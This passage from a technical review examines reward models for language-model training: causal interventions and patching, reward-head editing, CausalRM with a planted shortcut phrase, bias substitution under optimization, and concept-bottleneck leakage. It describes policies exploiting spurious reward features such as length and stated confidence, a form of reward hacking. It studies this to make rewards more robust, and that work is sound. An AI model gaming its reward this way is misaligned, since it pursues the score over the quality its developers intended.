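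Canby and colleagues used test sentences such as "the boy with the keys" followed by a missing verb, which should agree with "boy", not "keys". If an intervention is meant to make the subject plural, and a probe afterwards gives an 80% probability that it is, completeness is 0.8. If another probe's probability that the nearby noun is plural falls from 90% to 60%, selectivity is 1 − 0.3/0.9 = 0.67, where 0.9 is the largest possible change. The reliability score is the harmonic mean of the two, which is 0.73 here. The harmonic mean is low if either number is low, so an intervention that does nothing cannot score well just by being perfectly selective.

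In BERT's last layer, the deletion method used in amnesic probing had a completeness of 0.33, a selectivity of 0.78 and a reliability of 0.46. Another method used the same classifiers but pushed each vector to the opposite side of their boundaries, turning singular into plural. It had a completeness of 1.00, a selectivity of 0.72 and a reliability of 0.83. Nonlinear methods also changed the attribute well in that layer, but their selectivity was at most 0.40. They were more reliable than the linear methods in the first nine of BERT's twelve layers.

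The test may be somewhat biased against deletion. Every subject in an English sentence is either singular or plural, so the probes had not been trained on vectors like the ones deletion produces. Still, Canby and colleagues found that more reliable interventions generally had larger effects on BERT's choice of verb. An experiment with an unreliable intervention could therefore easily miss an attribute that a model uses.

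Selectivity is at least as important for a reward model. If an intervention on honesty also changes the model's estimate of length, the score may change even if honesty has no effect on the score.

### Contributions and causes in two reward models

Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, a single-author preprint from April, applied these tools to Skywork-Reward and ArmoRM. Each of these reward models has 32 layers, and each layer has an attention component, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP, which processes every token separately. All 64 components add their outputs to a running total, and the reward head reads the total at the last token. Ignoring a normalization step, the reward is

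r = w · e + Σ w · cᵢ + b,

where w is the head's weight vector, e the last token's initial vector, cᵢ the output of component i at that token, and b a constant. Each term w · cᵢ is one component's direct contribution to the score.

The last few MLPs matter most by this measure. The final MLP was among the top ten contributors for at least 192 of 200 pairs of answers, for each model and each quality tested. But direct contributions leave out a component's influence through later components. Nadaf therefore also patched each component, copying its activations from the rejected answer into the run on the preferred answer, and compared the resulting score changes with the direct contributions.

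The ranking of components by direct contribution did not match the ranking by patching effect. The average rank correlation was −0.256 for Skywork and −0.027 for ArmoRM. For a helpfulness pair on Skywork, the last three MLPs made the largest direct contributions, at 5.6, 1.9 and 0.9 points. The first two MLPs had the largest patching effects, at 30.3 and 11.5 points, followed by the first attention component, at 6.1. Patching the late MLPs had almost no effect.

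These averages come from very little data. Patching all the components takes about half an hour per pair, and Nadaf did it for one pair each for helpfulness, correctness and safety. The six correlations ranged from −0.445 to +0.125. ArmoRM weights its 19 ratings differently depending on the prompt, but the analysis uses a simple average instead, so the ArmoRM results describe an approximation of the reward.

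The patching effects are also difficult to interpret. The first layers mainly encode which words are present, and Nadaf patched whole sequences, so a patch there largely swaps one answer's text for the other's. This would strongly affect any reward model's score, whatever attributes the model uses. The swap is also incomplete, because the preferred answer's initial vectors remain in the running total. Replacing one answer completely with the other would change the score by the difference between their scores, which averaged 6.4 points for helpfulness pairs on Skywork. A change of 30 points suggests that the mixture of two texts was unlike anything the model normally processes.

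Late components may have small effects because the patches cover only the positions that both answers have. If the preferred answer is longer, its last token keeps its own activations, so patching the last MLP cannot change the score. If it is shorter, its last token receives the activations of a token from the middle of the other answer. In both cases, the patch does not exchange the two values that the direct contributions compare. Nadaf instead attributes the small effects to redundancy, with other paths making up for a patched component, but no component comes after the last MLP to do this.

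Direct contributions and causal effects are different quantities and need not agree. It is still unclear how much they disagree in reward models. Finding out would require patching many more pairs of answers, preferably answers that have the same length and differ in one attribute.

### Adding a concept's direction

Nadaf also tested six named concepts. For each, the method finds a direction v of length 1 in the same way as the simplest probe, from texts with and without the concept. It then adds different multiples α of v to an answer's vector, records the reward, and reports the slope as the concept's causal effect. It also reports the cosine between v and the head's weights w, which measures how closely the two directions align. For Skywork, the results were:

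| Concept | Cosine with the head | Slope | Slope divided by cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.340 | 1.002 | 2.95 |
| Verbosity | 0.323 | 0.911 | 2.82 |
| Helpfulness | 0.290 | 0.847 | 2.92 |
| Formality | 0.287 | 0.825 | 2.87 |
| Confidence | 0.261 | 0.766 | 2.93 |
| Hedging | 0.245 | 0.711 | 2.90 |

The last column, which is not in the preprint, is nearly constant. This is what one would expect if the direction was added at the last layer. Only the head comes after that layer, apart from the normalization, so

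r(h + αv) − r(h) = α(w · v) = α‖w‖ cos(w, v).

The slope is then the cosine multiplied by the length of w, and that length is the same for every concept. The straight lines Nadaf found when plotting reward against α follow from the same formula. An appendix lists the last layer as the default for this test, and the preprint mentions no other layer for the experiment. The "causal" slope therefore almost certainly repeats the cosine measurement and adds no independent evidence that Skywork uses these concepts.

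The directions also may not represent the concepts they are named after. Confidence and hedging are close to opposites, but moving along either direction raises the reward by a similar amount. In a separate test with two pairs of answers, Skywork gave lower scores to confident wording, even though the slope for confidence is positive. The example texts for the six concepts may share some other quality that the head rewards. Adding the directions in an earlier layer would be a better test, because the rest of the model would then process the change.

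### Editing the reward head

If a direction in the last layer leads to wrong rankings, a developer can remove it exactly from the weights of a linear head and check whether the rankings of new answers improve. Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026) did this in *HARVE* for eight reward models with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters.

They first built a benchmark of 1,203 pairs, each with a good answer and one that exploits a known weakness of reward models, for example by citing fake authorities or dropping necessary caveats. In the 784 pairs about law, policy and compliance, the two answers have almost the same length. For each reward model, the researchers chose three or four types of exploit that it handled badly. They took the training pairs in which the model had preferred the bad answer and averaged the difference between the bad and the good answer's vectors. This gives one direction per type. If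 P is the projection onto the space that these directions span, the new head is

w′ = w − αPw.

With α = 1, these directions have no effect on the head's output. The researchers chose α separately for each of the eight reward models, with values from 1.1 to 2.5. Because all of these values are above 1, the edited heads penalize what they used to reward. At 2.5, for example, a weight of 2 along one of the directions becomes −3.

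On new pairs with the chosen types of exploit, the share of correct rankings rose by an average of 21 percentage points according to the paper's text, or 24 according to its main table. Fine-tuning the reward models on examples from the same training set raised it by 7 points. For types of exploit not used to find the directions, the average gain was about 1 point. The text reports gains for all eight reward models on these types, but the table shows losses of 0.4 to 1.9 points for three of them.

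Accuracy on the hard part of RM-Bench, a separate benchmark, rose by 1 to 21 points for seven of the eight models. Liu and colleagues also considered RM-Bench results when choosing α, so this was not a fully independent test.

HARVE provides better evidence than a probe that the reward model uses an attribute. The encoder is unchanged, so the improvement on new pairs must come from changing the head's weights along the harmful directions. It is less certain what these directions represent. They had an average cosine of 0.40 with a direction for general style, which the researchers derived by comparing long and short answers. Removing style alone lowered accuracy on the chosen exploits by 0.8 points, while removing only the part of the harmful directions unrelated to style raised it by 5.3 points and removing the full directions raised it by 16.7. The harmful directions evidently combine style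 with something else, and no single name describes them well.

Similar edits can start from a named attribute. After Fein and colleagues removed a length direction from five reward models, the correlation between reward and length among answers to the same prompt was at most 0.09 in two evaluations. *BiasReducer* finds the direction in which the vector varies with an attribute's learned feature and adjusts the head along it. It uses an adjustment that changes rewards a lot while limiting the loss of accuracy on held-out preferences.

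### Separating causal from spurious factors

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces CausalRM, a reward model whose training is meant to keep it from relying on irrelevant attributes such as length. CausalRM divides the encoder's vector into two smaller ones. The reward head receives only the "causal" vector, and the other is supposed to absorb the irrelevant attributes.

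Several losses encourage this division. One trains the causal vector to predict people's preferences, and another penalizes the information it retains. The two vectors together must also reconstruct the original, so that information isn't discarded. A second head is trained to predict preferences from the non-causal vector, while the encoder is trained to make that head fail.

The researchers compared CausalRM with a standard reward model on mathematics and dialogue. The table gives the percentage of pairs ranked correctly.

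| Test pairs | Standard | CausalRM |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, same source as training | 67.9 | 70.1 |
| Mathematics, new sources | 83.0 | 85.6 |
| Dialogue, same source as training | 70.6 | 72.3 |
| Dialogue, new sources | 59.7 | 62.3 |

In another experiment, the researchers planted a shortcut by adding a stock opening phrase to 80% of the preferred answers in the dialogue training data and 20% of the rejected ones. In the test data, preferred and rejected answers were equally likely to have it. Compared with training on clean data, the standard model lost 11.4 points on test pairs from the training source and CausalRM lost 1.7. On pairs from new sources, the standard model lost 5.8 points and CausalRM lost 1.1.

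The design guarantees that changing the non-causal vector alone does not change the reward, but not that the contents of either vector match its name. The causal vector is trained to predict preferences, and an attribute can predict them without being a reason for them. At the old table, closeness to the edge predicts every preference, so it could end up in the causal vector, and the second head would help remove it from the non-causal one. The planted phrase also predicted preferences during training, so the losses do not by themselves explain why CausalRM relied on it less. The penalty on information may have helped, but the test shows only that the method worked for this shortcut.

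### From test inputs to optimization

All these interventions measure what a reward model uses on a given set of inputs. Training a policy on the reward changes the inputs. Reinforcement learning for language models usually balances the reward against a penalty for moving away from a starting policy π₀. In theory, the best policy gives an answer y the probability

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β),

where β is the strength of the penalty. With β = 0.02, an attribute that adds just 0.1 to the reward makes an answer about 150 times as likely relative to an otherwise equal one, because exp(5) is 148. An effect that looks negligible in a patching experiment can therefore dominate after optimization.

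Correcting one bias can redirect a policy towards another. Suppose a head has weights of 0.4 for length, 0.3 for confidence and 1 for correctness. A long, cautious, correct answer has values of 2, 0 and 1 and scores 1.8. A shorter, confident and partly wrong answer has values of 1, 2 and 0.6 and scores 1.6. If a developer sets the weight for length to zero, the scores become 1.0 and 1.2, and the policy learns to prefer the worse answer. The edit removes the bias towards length, as intended, but that bias had been offsetting the bias towards confidence.

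*Reward Bias Substitution* reports something similar in practice, from training a small Llama model on a Skywork reward with a length penalty. With the strongest penalty, average answer length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor open-ended accuracy. Multiple-choice accuracy stayed the same throughout, so a developer who checked only that and length would have considered the penalty a success.

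The paper also proves that this problem affects every score computed on a fixed set of test answers. Even someone who knew the true reward of each test answer could not tell from such a score whether an edit had removed a bias, shifted optimization to another bias, or overcorrected. With the test answers and both versions of the reward held fixed, changing only the starting policy can produce each of these outcomes. The proof covers any comparison of scores before and after an edit, including those used to evaluate HARVE, which Liu and colleagues did not test in policy training.

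The measured correlation between reward and length also depends on how answers are grouped. In one test, a published correction reduced the average size of this correlation from 0.32 to 0.04 across all answers. But a policy that picks the best of several answers compares only answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, the correction left three of the four strongest reward models with a larger correlation than before, now in favour of shorter answers.

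Yang and colleagues did train policies, and their results show that held-out accuracy can be a poor predictor of how well a reward works in optimization. On mathematics from new sources, the standard reward model ranked 83.0% of pairs correctly, and InfoRM, an earlier method that compresses the encoder's vector without dividing it, ranked 82.5% correctly. Policies trained on the standard reward solved 83.1% of the problems, but those trained on InfoRM's reward solved only 49.9%, compared with 80.0% for the policy before training. InfoRM's predicted rewards diverged sharply from the policy's actual accuracy during training, so the reward was at least partly responsible for the drop. With Yang and colleagues' own reward, policies solved 89.6%, and predicted reward and accuracy moved together.

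Developers can narrow the gap by repeating their measurements on answers from the optimized policy. *Reward Bias Substitution* recommends using an edited reward to select answers or train briefly, with at least two different starting policies. It also recommends recording changes in length, confidence and sycophancy along with correctness. None of the 30 published corrections it surveyed provided enough evidence to show that a bias had disappeared without another taking its place.

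## Do bottleneck concepts carry only what their names say?

Suppose a reward model has a concept score called "helpful". Half of all answers are helpful, and half of both the helpful and the unhelpful answers are long.

| Answer | "Helpful" score |
|---|---|
| Long and helpful | 0.9 |
| Short and helpful | 0.8 |
| Long and unhelpful | 0.2 |
| Short and unhelpful | 0.1 |

If every helpfulness score above 0.5 counts as "helpful", the model labels every answer correctly, so its concept accuracy is 100%. But when two answers are equally helpful, the longer one always scores higher. This is concept leakage, because the score carries information about length, which its name doesn't cover.

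The difference of 0.1 matters once a policy is trained on the score. Suppose the policy starts by writing all four kinds of answer equally often. The best policy again multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(score/β), where a smaller β means a weaker penalty for departing from the starting policy. With β = 0.05, unhelpful answers practically disappear, and 88% of the remaining answers are long. With β = 0.02, more than 99% are long. Training has made the policy more helpful, as intended, but has also made it favor longer answers. If the developers rounded the score to 0 or 1 before using it, the policy would become just as helpful, and half of its answers would still be short.

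### How training produces leakage

Researchers noticed leakage soon after Koh and colleagues introduced the concept bottleneck in 2020. As *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* recounts, Margeloiu and colleagues showed in 2021 that an accurate concept predictor may rely on parts of an image unrelated to the concept. The same year, Mahinpei and colleagues showed that soft scores, which can take any value between 0 and 1, let a model pass on information about other concepts or about the final label. In 2022, Havasi and colleagues linked leakage to concept lists that do not fully determine the label, and proposed rounding the scores.

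Joint training, in which λ sets the weight of the concept loss, encourages leakage, where a concept score carries information that its name doesn't describe. Suppose annotators preferred the longer of two helpful answers, and both have a "helpful" score of 0.9. Their rewards are equal, so the Bradley-Terry loss is 0.69. Lowering the shorter answer's score to 0.8 adds 0.12 to the concept loss. But if the reward head multiplies the score by 10, the longer answer's reward is now higher by 1, and the Bradley-Terry loss falls to 0.31. The total loss goes down whenever λ is less than about 3.2.

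Raising λ does not remove the incentive, because the head can use a larger weight. With a weight of 100, a gap of 0.01 between the scores gives the long answer the same lead, and the leak lowers the total loss for any λ up to about 34.

Sequential training, in which the head learns from finished concept scores, can leak too. A long answer may contain more evidence of helpfulness, which makes the concept predictor more confident. If annotators like long answers, the head can then exploit that confidence.

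### Three ways to measure leakage

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, distinguish two kinds of leakage. In concepts-task leakage (CTL), a score tells more about the final label than the true concept does. In interconcept leakage (ICL), two scores tell more about each other than the two true concepts do. Let cᵢ be the true value of concept i, ĉᵢ its score and y the label. The measures are

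CTLᵢ = max(0, (I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)) / H(y)),

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ) / √(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ) / √(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ))).

Here H is entropy, and I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. CTL and ICL both range from 0 to 1, and a model's overall score on each is an average over its concepts or pairs of concepts.

Suppose annotators approve only long, helpful answers, and the entropy of their approval is 0.81 bits. Knowing whether an answer is helpful provides 0.31 bits of information about approval, but the "helpful" score provides all 0.81, because only approved answers score 0.9. CTL is the score's extra information divided by the entropy of approval, or 0.50/0.81 = 0.62. If the list also includes a concept "long" with scores of 0.9 and 0.1, the two scores share 1 bit of information although the true concepts share none, and ICL is 1/√2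 = 0.71.

Now suppose annotators approve every helpful answer, whatever its length. CTL drops to 0, because length no longer gives any information about approval. But the scores have not changed, and a policy trained on them would still learn to write long answers. If length is also missing from the list of concepts, neither measure detects the leak.

Parisini and colleagues tested their measures on classifiers for images and tables of numbers. They replaced all of a model's concept scores with the true values and measured how far its accuracy then fell below that of a head trained on true concepts. The table shows two pairs of models that look almost identical before this replacement but differ after it.

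| Data | Model | Concept accuracy (%) | Label accuracy (%) | Shortfall after correction (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table of numbers | Scores from 0 to 1, λ = 5 | 99.3 | 99.0 | 0.0 |
| Table of numbers | Unbounded scores, λ = 5 | 99.5 | 99.1 | 30.1 |
| Coloured 3D shapes | Scores from 0 to 1, λ = 0.1 | 100 | 100 | 0.0 |
| Coloured 3D shapes | Scores from 0 to 1, λ = 0.01 | 100 | 100 | 67.4 |

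CTL and ICL identified the leakier model in each pair. Across eight datasets, CTL's correlation with the shortfall ranged from 0.49 to 0.84, and ICL's from 0.41 to 0.86. The correlation for an older measure, the Oracle Impurity Score, ranged from −0.06 to 0.82. These results concern how models respond to corrections, not whether their predictions stay accurate on new kinds of input.

The experiments also suggested several causes of leakage. Leakage fell as λ rose, but never to zero, and when λ exceeded about 10 the models sometimes failed to learn the label or leaked more again. Unbounded scores leaked more than scores between 0 and 1. Removing concepts from the list increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons. Using a linear head for a task that depends on combinations of concepts increased leakage in 7 of 9 comparisons, because the model stored the missing combinations in the concept scores.

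Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, instead measure what the scores add for someone who already has all the true concepts:

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c).

They estimate the two terms by training one classifier on the true concepts and another on the true concepts plus the scores. When annotators approve only long, helpful answers and length is not on the list, the result is 0.5 bits. This measure can detect leakage that CTL misses. If the "helpful" score reflected only length, CTL would be 0, because length is exactly as informative about approval as helpfulness is, but the conditional measure would still be 0.5 bits. However, the conditional measure drops to 0 once length is on the list, even if the "helpful" score still carries length. ICL detects that leakage.

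On synthetic data with 30 levels of leakage, Makonnen and colleagues' estimates almost always fell as the true leakage fell. A few estimates were negative, although the quantity being estimated cannot be, so small values should be interpreted with caution.

The third measure compares the accuracy of two classifiers. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, sort concepts by how strongly they correlate with the label, weakest first. They train one classifier on the true values of the first ℓ concepts and another on the model's scores for them. Any gain in accuracy from using the scores counts as leakage. They average this gain over all ℓ and scale it so that the maximum is 1. If annotators approve only answers that are both long and helpful, the "helpful" score would get the maximum, because it predicts approval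 perfectly and the true concept cannot.

Standard bottleneck models had leakage scores of 0.18 on pictures of 3D shapes, 0.41 on photographs of celebrities and 0.10 on birds. When a small vision-language model, rather than people, supplied the concept labels for the celebrity photographs, leakage rose to 0.99, while the quality of the final predictions stayed the same. Leakage can also be low because the concept scores contain little information. One model had a leakage score of 0.01 on birds but was very poor at identifying the species.

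### Removing leakage and what it costs

The most thorough remedy is to train the concept scores independently of the label and round them to 0 or 1. When Parisini and colleagues tested this, CTL and ICL were not significantly different from zero. Rounding alone is less reliable. Makonnen and colleagues cite Mahinpei and colleagues' finding that binary concepts can also leak, though less. A jointly trained model might misclassify some short helpful answers as unhelpful because this improves its predictions of what annotators prefer. Independent training avoids this because it doesn't adjust the concept scores to improve those predictions.

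Independently trained models lose accuracy when the list of concepts is incomplete. *In Defense of Information Leakage* reports that one such model, with 22 of the 112 bird attributes, identified only 47.6% of birds correctly.

Rounding causes further problems for rewards. With ten binary concepts and fixed weights for each prompt, a reward model can give at most 1,024 different scores to the answers to that prompt, and it gives the same score to any two answers with the same concepts. Razin and colleagues' result on reward variance suggests that training would be slow if most of the policy's answers get the same score. Rounding also gives full credit to an unhelpful answer that barely passes the cutoff, and optimization may find such answers.

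In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) point out that a standard bottleneck trains each score to predict its concept but does not prevent the score from carrying other information. In the worst case, a score could encode the entire input. To limit this, they propose a penalty that allows graded scores.

Their method, the Minimal Concept Bottleneck Model, also trains each score to be predictable from its concept alone. For a yes-or-no concept, the target is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent, and the penalty is half the squared distance from the target. If a long helpful answer scores 3.4 for helpfulness and a short one scores 2.6, each gets a penalty of 0.08. The penalty is zero for both only if both score 3. Training also adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every score, which would make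 a gap of 0.8 hard for the head to use.

This makes corrections simpler too. A standard bottleneck squeezes each concept's score into the range from 0 to 1, and a concept that is certainly present corresponds to an infinite score before squeezing. People correcting a concept therefore usually insert the 95th percentile of the scores, but here they can insert 3. For concepts with numerical ratings, the target is proportional to the rating, which would suit a reward that has to distinguish good answers from excellent ones. However, the penalty cannot add a missing concept. As it removes more of the other information, the model's accuracy moves closer to what the listed concepts allow.

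### The case for letting some information through

*In Defense of Information Leakage*, by Mateo Espinosa Zarlenga, argues that this loss of accuracy is often too great. A model that ignores everything outside an incomplete list of concepts will often be wrong. Its explanations also remain incomplete after leakage is removed, because they still omit any reasons that aren't on the list.

Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. First, the extra information must include everything about the label that the input contains and the listed concepts lack. Formally, I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C), where Y is the label, R is the extra information, C is the set of listed concepts and X is the input. Second, the information each listed concept carries about the label must be in the part of the representation that a correction changes.

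To encourage this, he adds a loss that measures how well the model predicts the label after someone has corrected every concept. With the same 22 attributes and 500 unnamed channels, a model trained this way identified 73.3% of birds correctly, almost 26 percentage points more than the independently trained model. Its concept scores were about as good, and people could still improve its predictions by correcting those scores.

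With the extra loss, the leaky model also seemed to use the concepts much as the other model did. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five inputs with the largest weights in the two models. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same. The average was 4.5 for two models trained with different random seeds, and 2.0 when the leaky model was trained without the extra loss. This is good evidence that the named concepts kept their role. But 500 small weights can add up to a large influence, and much of the gain in accuracy must have come from information that none of the concept names describe.

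This argument is strong when a classifier will see the same kind of birds after training. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage may help models learn shortcuts, but regards this as a general problem with neural networks and leaves it aside. Reward designers cannot leave it aside, because optimization searches for such shortcuts.

### Partial corrections

Espinosa Zarlenga also co-authored *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, which proves that a correction can increase the error by any amount even if one of his two conditions holds exactly and the other almost exactly.

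Double counting is one way this could happen. Suppose a "helpful" score wrongly gives 0 instead of 1 to very brief but helpful answers, and an unnamed channel has learned to add 1 for them, so the reward is right. If a person corrects the score to 1, the channel still adds its 1, and the reward becomes 2.

The researchers tested this with 80 lists of 50 bird attributes, correcting the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. With Espinosa Zarlenga's extra loss, correcting all 50 concepts reduced the average error. But in 91.2% of the orders, the error was at some stage higher than with no corrections. People who oversee a model will rarely check all 50 concepts, so they could stop at such a stage.

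The researchers then added a penalty for each correction that increases the error. This lowered the share of orders with a harmful stage to 51.4% and the average worst increase in the loss from 0.0054 to 0.0004. Accuracy stayed at about 78%. Even before the new penalty, most of the harm was slight, so the high percentage exaggerates the practical danger. Harm was more common when the list explained less of the label, which is also when leakage is most useful.

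### Leakage on new kinds of input

Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, tested leaky models on data that differed from the training data. The models sorted pictures of fictional robots into two types, partly by whether the robots' feet were pointed or flat. The concept list named only the six foot shapes in the training pictures, but the test pictures included four more. About 40% of the test robots had one of these new shapes, so every foot concept on the list was false for them.

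Skirzyński and colleagues compared a standard bottleneck with three designs that let more information through. Concept Embedding Models (CEMs) represent each concept by a vector instead of a number. ProbCBM treats concepts as uncertain quantities, and ECBM learns to detect concepts and predict labels at the same time. The table shows accuracy on the test robots.

| Model | No corrections (%) | All listed concepts corrected (%) |
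|---|---|---|
| Standard bottleneck | 77.6 | 85.7 |
| CEM | 85.8 | 87.6 |
| ProbCBM | 86.1 | 86.1 |
| ECBM | 74.0 | 84.3 |

This partly supports the defence of leakage, because two of the three leakier models did much better than the standard bottleneck, even on shifted data, before anyone corrected them. But none of them did better than an ordinary network without concepts, which reached 88%.

The leaked information did not help more because it was in a form that a head trained on familiar robots could not use reliably on new ones. A probe trained on the CEM's vectors for robots with new foot shapes could tell pointed from flat feet with 99% accuracy, but a probe trained on robots with familiar shapes was only 30% to 90% accurate on the new ones. A reward head may have the same difficulty when a policy begins to write new kinds of answers.

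Another experiment provides a simple test for leakage. Skirzyński and colleagues replaced each model's concept scores with its own answers, rounded to yes or no, so no concept changed from present to absent or the reverse. Yet when the concepts or their labels came from automated tools, accuracy dropped about as much as it did when the true labels replaced the scores. With labels from CLIP, the image and caption model, the standard bottleneck's accuracy fell from 71.9% to 53.6% after all its concepts were corrected. The researchers conclude that the models relied on leakage. However, rounding also removes legitimate uncertainty about a concept, so a small drop would not prove that a model leaks.

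*In Defense of Information Leakage* itself cites a 2025 study by Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues as evidence that leakage can make corrections much less effective when the data shift.

### Concept frustration

If leakage often results from an incomplete list of concepts, it would help to know when one is missing. In *Concept frustration*, Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) look for signs that an unnamed concept disturbs the relation between two named ones. They imagine a traveller who believes the Earth is flat and describes places by their distances from the North and South Poles. The traveller expects that moving closer to one pole means moving away from the other, but diving into the ocean brings both closer, which makes no sense without the concept of depth.

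The method takes the directions of named concepts from a bottleneck model and unnamed directions from a sparse autoencoder. Let Z be the similarity between two named concepts, and S₁ and S₂ their similarities to an unnamed direction. The three are frustrated if Z and S₁S₂ have opposite signs. Suppose "confident" and "cautious" have a similarity of −0.5, but an unnamed direction for thoroughness has a similarity of 0.6 to one and 0.7 to the other. The product is +0.42, which is opposite in sign to −0.5, so this pair has a frustration of 0.42. The overall measure is the average of each pair's largest frustration.

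Ordinary geometric similarity did not detect frustration. Parisini and colleagues therefore trained a small network without a bottleneck on the same task and gave more weight to directions that affected its output. Across 600 synthetic datasets, the weighted measure was higher when the researchers had built in a contradiction. Bottleneck models were also less accurate when the missing concepts contradicted the listed ones than when they reinforced them, while the network without a bottleneck did equally well in both cases.

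They also tried the method on two real tasks, detecting sarcasm in headlines and telling gulls from terns. For sarcasm, the named concepts were positive and negative sentiment, and the missing one was sentiment intensity. Adding the missing concept reduced frustration in both tasks, but the evidence is weak because each p-value was 0.0488 and came from ten overlapping training sets. The researchers also chose the missing concepts in advance, so the tests do not show that the method can discover one.

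There are two obstacles to using the measure on rewards. First, if the network that supplies the weights is linear, each direction counts only through its product with a single weight vector, so all similarities are +1 or −1 and their signs can never contradict each other. Weighting the directions with a linear reward head would therefore always give zero, and researchers would have to train a nonlinear network or use an earlier layer. Second, the measure is above zero only when there is a contradiction. If the coffee robot's encoder represents closeness to the laptop and closeness to the table edge by the same direction, the missing laptop causes no frustration.

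### What carries over to rewards

Most of this evidence comes from classifiers, where the difference between concept values of 0.9 and 0.8 often doesn't matter. In a reward function, that difference determines which of two otherwise equal answers scores higher, and a policy can learn to exploit it.

Reward models also have several of the features that encourage leakage. Laguna and colleagues trained their Concept Bottleneck Reward Model jointly and judged its concept scores by their accuracy, but the classifiers of 3D shapes leaked severely even with perfect concept accuracy. The labels in their main experiment were a weighted sum of ten listed concepts, which human preferences probably are not. For example, people may like detail in correct answers but not in wrong ones. A weighted sum of "correct" and "detailed" cannot express this, and joint training could hide the combination in one of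 the scores.

ArmoRM learned its 19 ratings before its gate, which is closer to sequential training. Its adjustment for verbosity in effect counters one known case of interconcept leakage.

Developers could apply Skirzyński and colleagues' rounding test to such models by rounding each concept score to the nearest label annotators could have given and checking whether the reward still predicts people's preferences as well. A large drop would suggest that the reward depends on differences its labels do not record. But there may be no drop even when a score leaks information about length, if length does not help predict the preferences in the test. CTL, the conditional measure and the accuracy measure have the same limitation.

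Almudévar and colleagues' penalty is meant to reduce I(ĉᵢ; X | cᵢ), which measures all the information a score carries about the input X beyond the true concept. This quantity does not depend on preferences. For the "helpful" score it is 1 bit whether or not annotators care about length, so it suits reward designers better. However, it requires finely graded labels. If the labels are only "helpful" and "unhelpful", it also counts the higher score of a very helpful answer over a barely helpful one as leakage.

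## Do encoders trained on human similarity judgments generalize better?

Besides naming concepts, one way to make a reward depend on human distinctions is to train the encoder on human similarity judgments before fitting a reward to it. This only helps if the encoder also improves on tasks the judgments did not cover. Most tests of this use image encoders. Researchers fit a simple classifier to the encoder's vectors using a few labelled pictures, much as a linear reward head would learn from a small amount of feedback.

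### A linear transform fitted to human choices

An early method, from *Evaluating (and improving) the correspondence between deep neural networks and human representations* (2017), kept a network's features and learned only a weight for each, minimizing the squared error in predicting human similarity ratings. Later methods use odd-one-out choices and can also combine the features.

Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues (2023) developed one called gLocal in *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments*, using the THINGS choices. It learns a matrix W and a vector b, and replaces each picture's vector x with Wx + b. If S is the similarity of two transformed vectors, the predicted probability that people will find pictures i and j the most similar pair in a triplet is

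exp(Sᵢⱼ) / (exp(Sᵢⱼ) + exp(Sᵢₖ) + exp(Sⱼₖ)).

Suppose a dog and a fish have a similarity of 2, the dog and a sofa 1, and the fish and the sofa 0. The model then gives a 67% probability that people will reject the sofa. Training adjusts W and b to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

Most THINGS triplets show three unrelated kinds of object, so the choices mainly reveal broad categories such as animals or food. A transform fitted only to these choices can discard all other information. The usual penalty on large entries in W makes this more likely, because it shrinks every direction that does not help predict the choices. An encoder that detects the tilt of a cup could lose most of that information, since tilt rarely decides which of three random objects is the odd one out.

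gLocal therefore minimizes

(1 − α) · loss on human choices + α · loss on neighbours + λ‖W − wI‖²,

where w is the average of W's diagonal entries and I is the identity matrix. The last term pulls W towards a transform that only rescales the vectors. The loss on neighbours penalizes changes in which ImageNet pictures lie close to one another. In one CLIP encoder, gLocal preserved the nearest neighbour of 76.3% of pictures. A naive transform with only the usual penalty preserved it for 12.2%.

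The table shows the results for a CLIP encoder trained on about 2 billion captioned pictures. The few-shot classifiers learned from five examples per category. In anomaly detection, the encoder has to distinguish pictures of a familiar category from all others, and the score is 100 times the AUROC.

| Measure | Original | Naive transform | gLocal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with THINGS choices (%) | 47.5 | 60.5 | 60.4 |
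| Few-shot accuracy (%) | 71.1 | 50.7 | 72.3 |
| Anomaly detection | 94.8 | 93.1 | 96.7 |

The two transforms agreed with people equally well, but the naive one lowered few-shot accuracy by 20 points and gLocal raised it by one. The agreement scores alone were not enough to predict which encoder would generalize better. With two other CLIP encoders, gLocal raised accuracy by about 2 points and the naive transform lowered it by 12 and 20 points.

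gLocal helped most when the task depended on broad categories. In one test, classifiers sorted pictures into 13 such categories, and the test pictures showed different subcategories from the training pictures. One encoder's accuracy rose from 65.3% to 71.9%. On the two most fine-grained tasks, which involved textures and a hundred kinds of object, two of the four CLIP encoders lost between 0.5 and 1.1 points. For encoders trained only on ImageNet, gLocal improved accuracy on broad categories but had almost no effect on the other few-shot tasks. Muttenthaler and colleagues suspect that those encoders lack some of the concepts people use, which a linear transform cannot add.

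They also fitted gLocal to triplets in which the object labeled as the odd one out was always one that people had not chosen. This either changed nothing or made the encoder considerably worse, so the gains seem to come from the information in the human choices.

### Judgments about layout and detail

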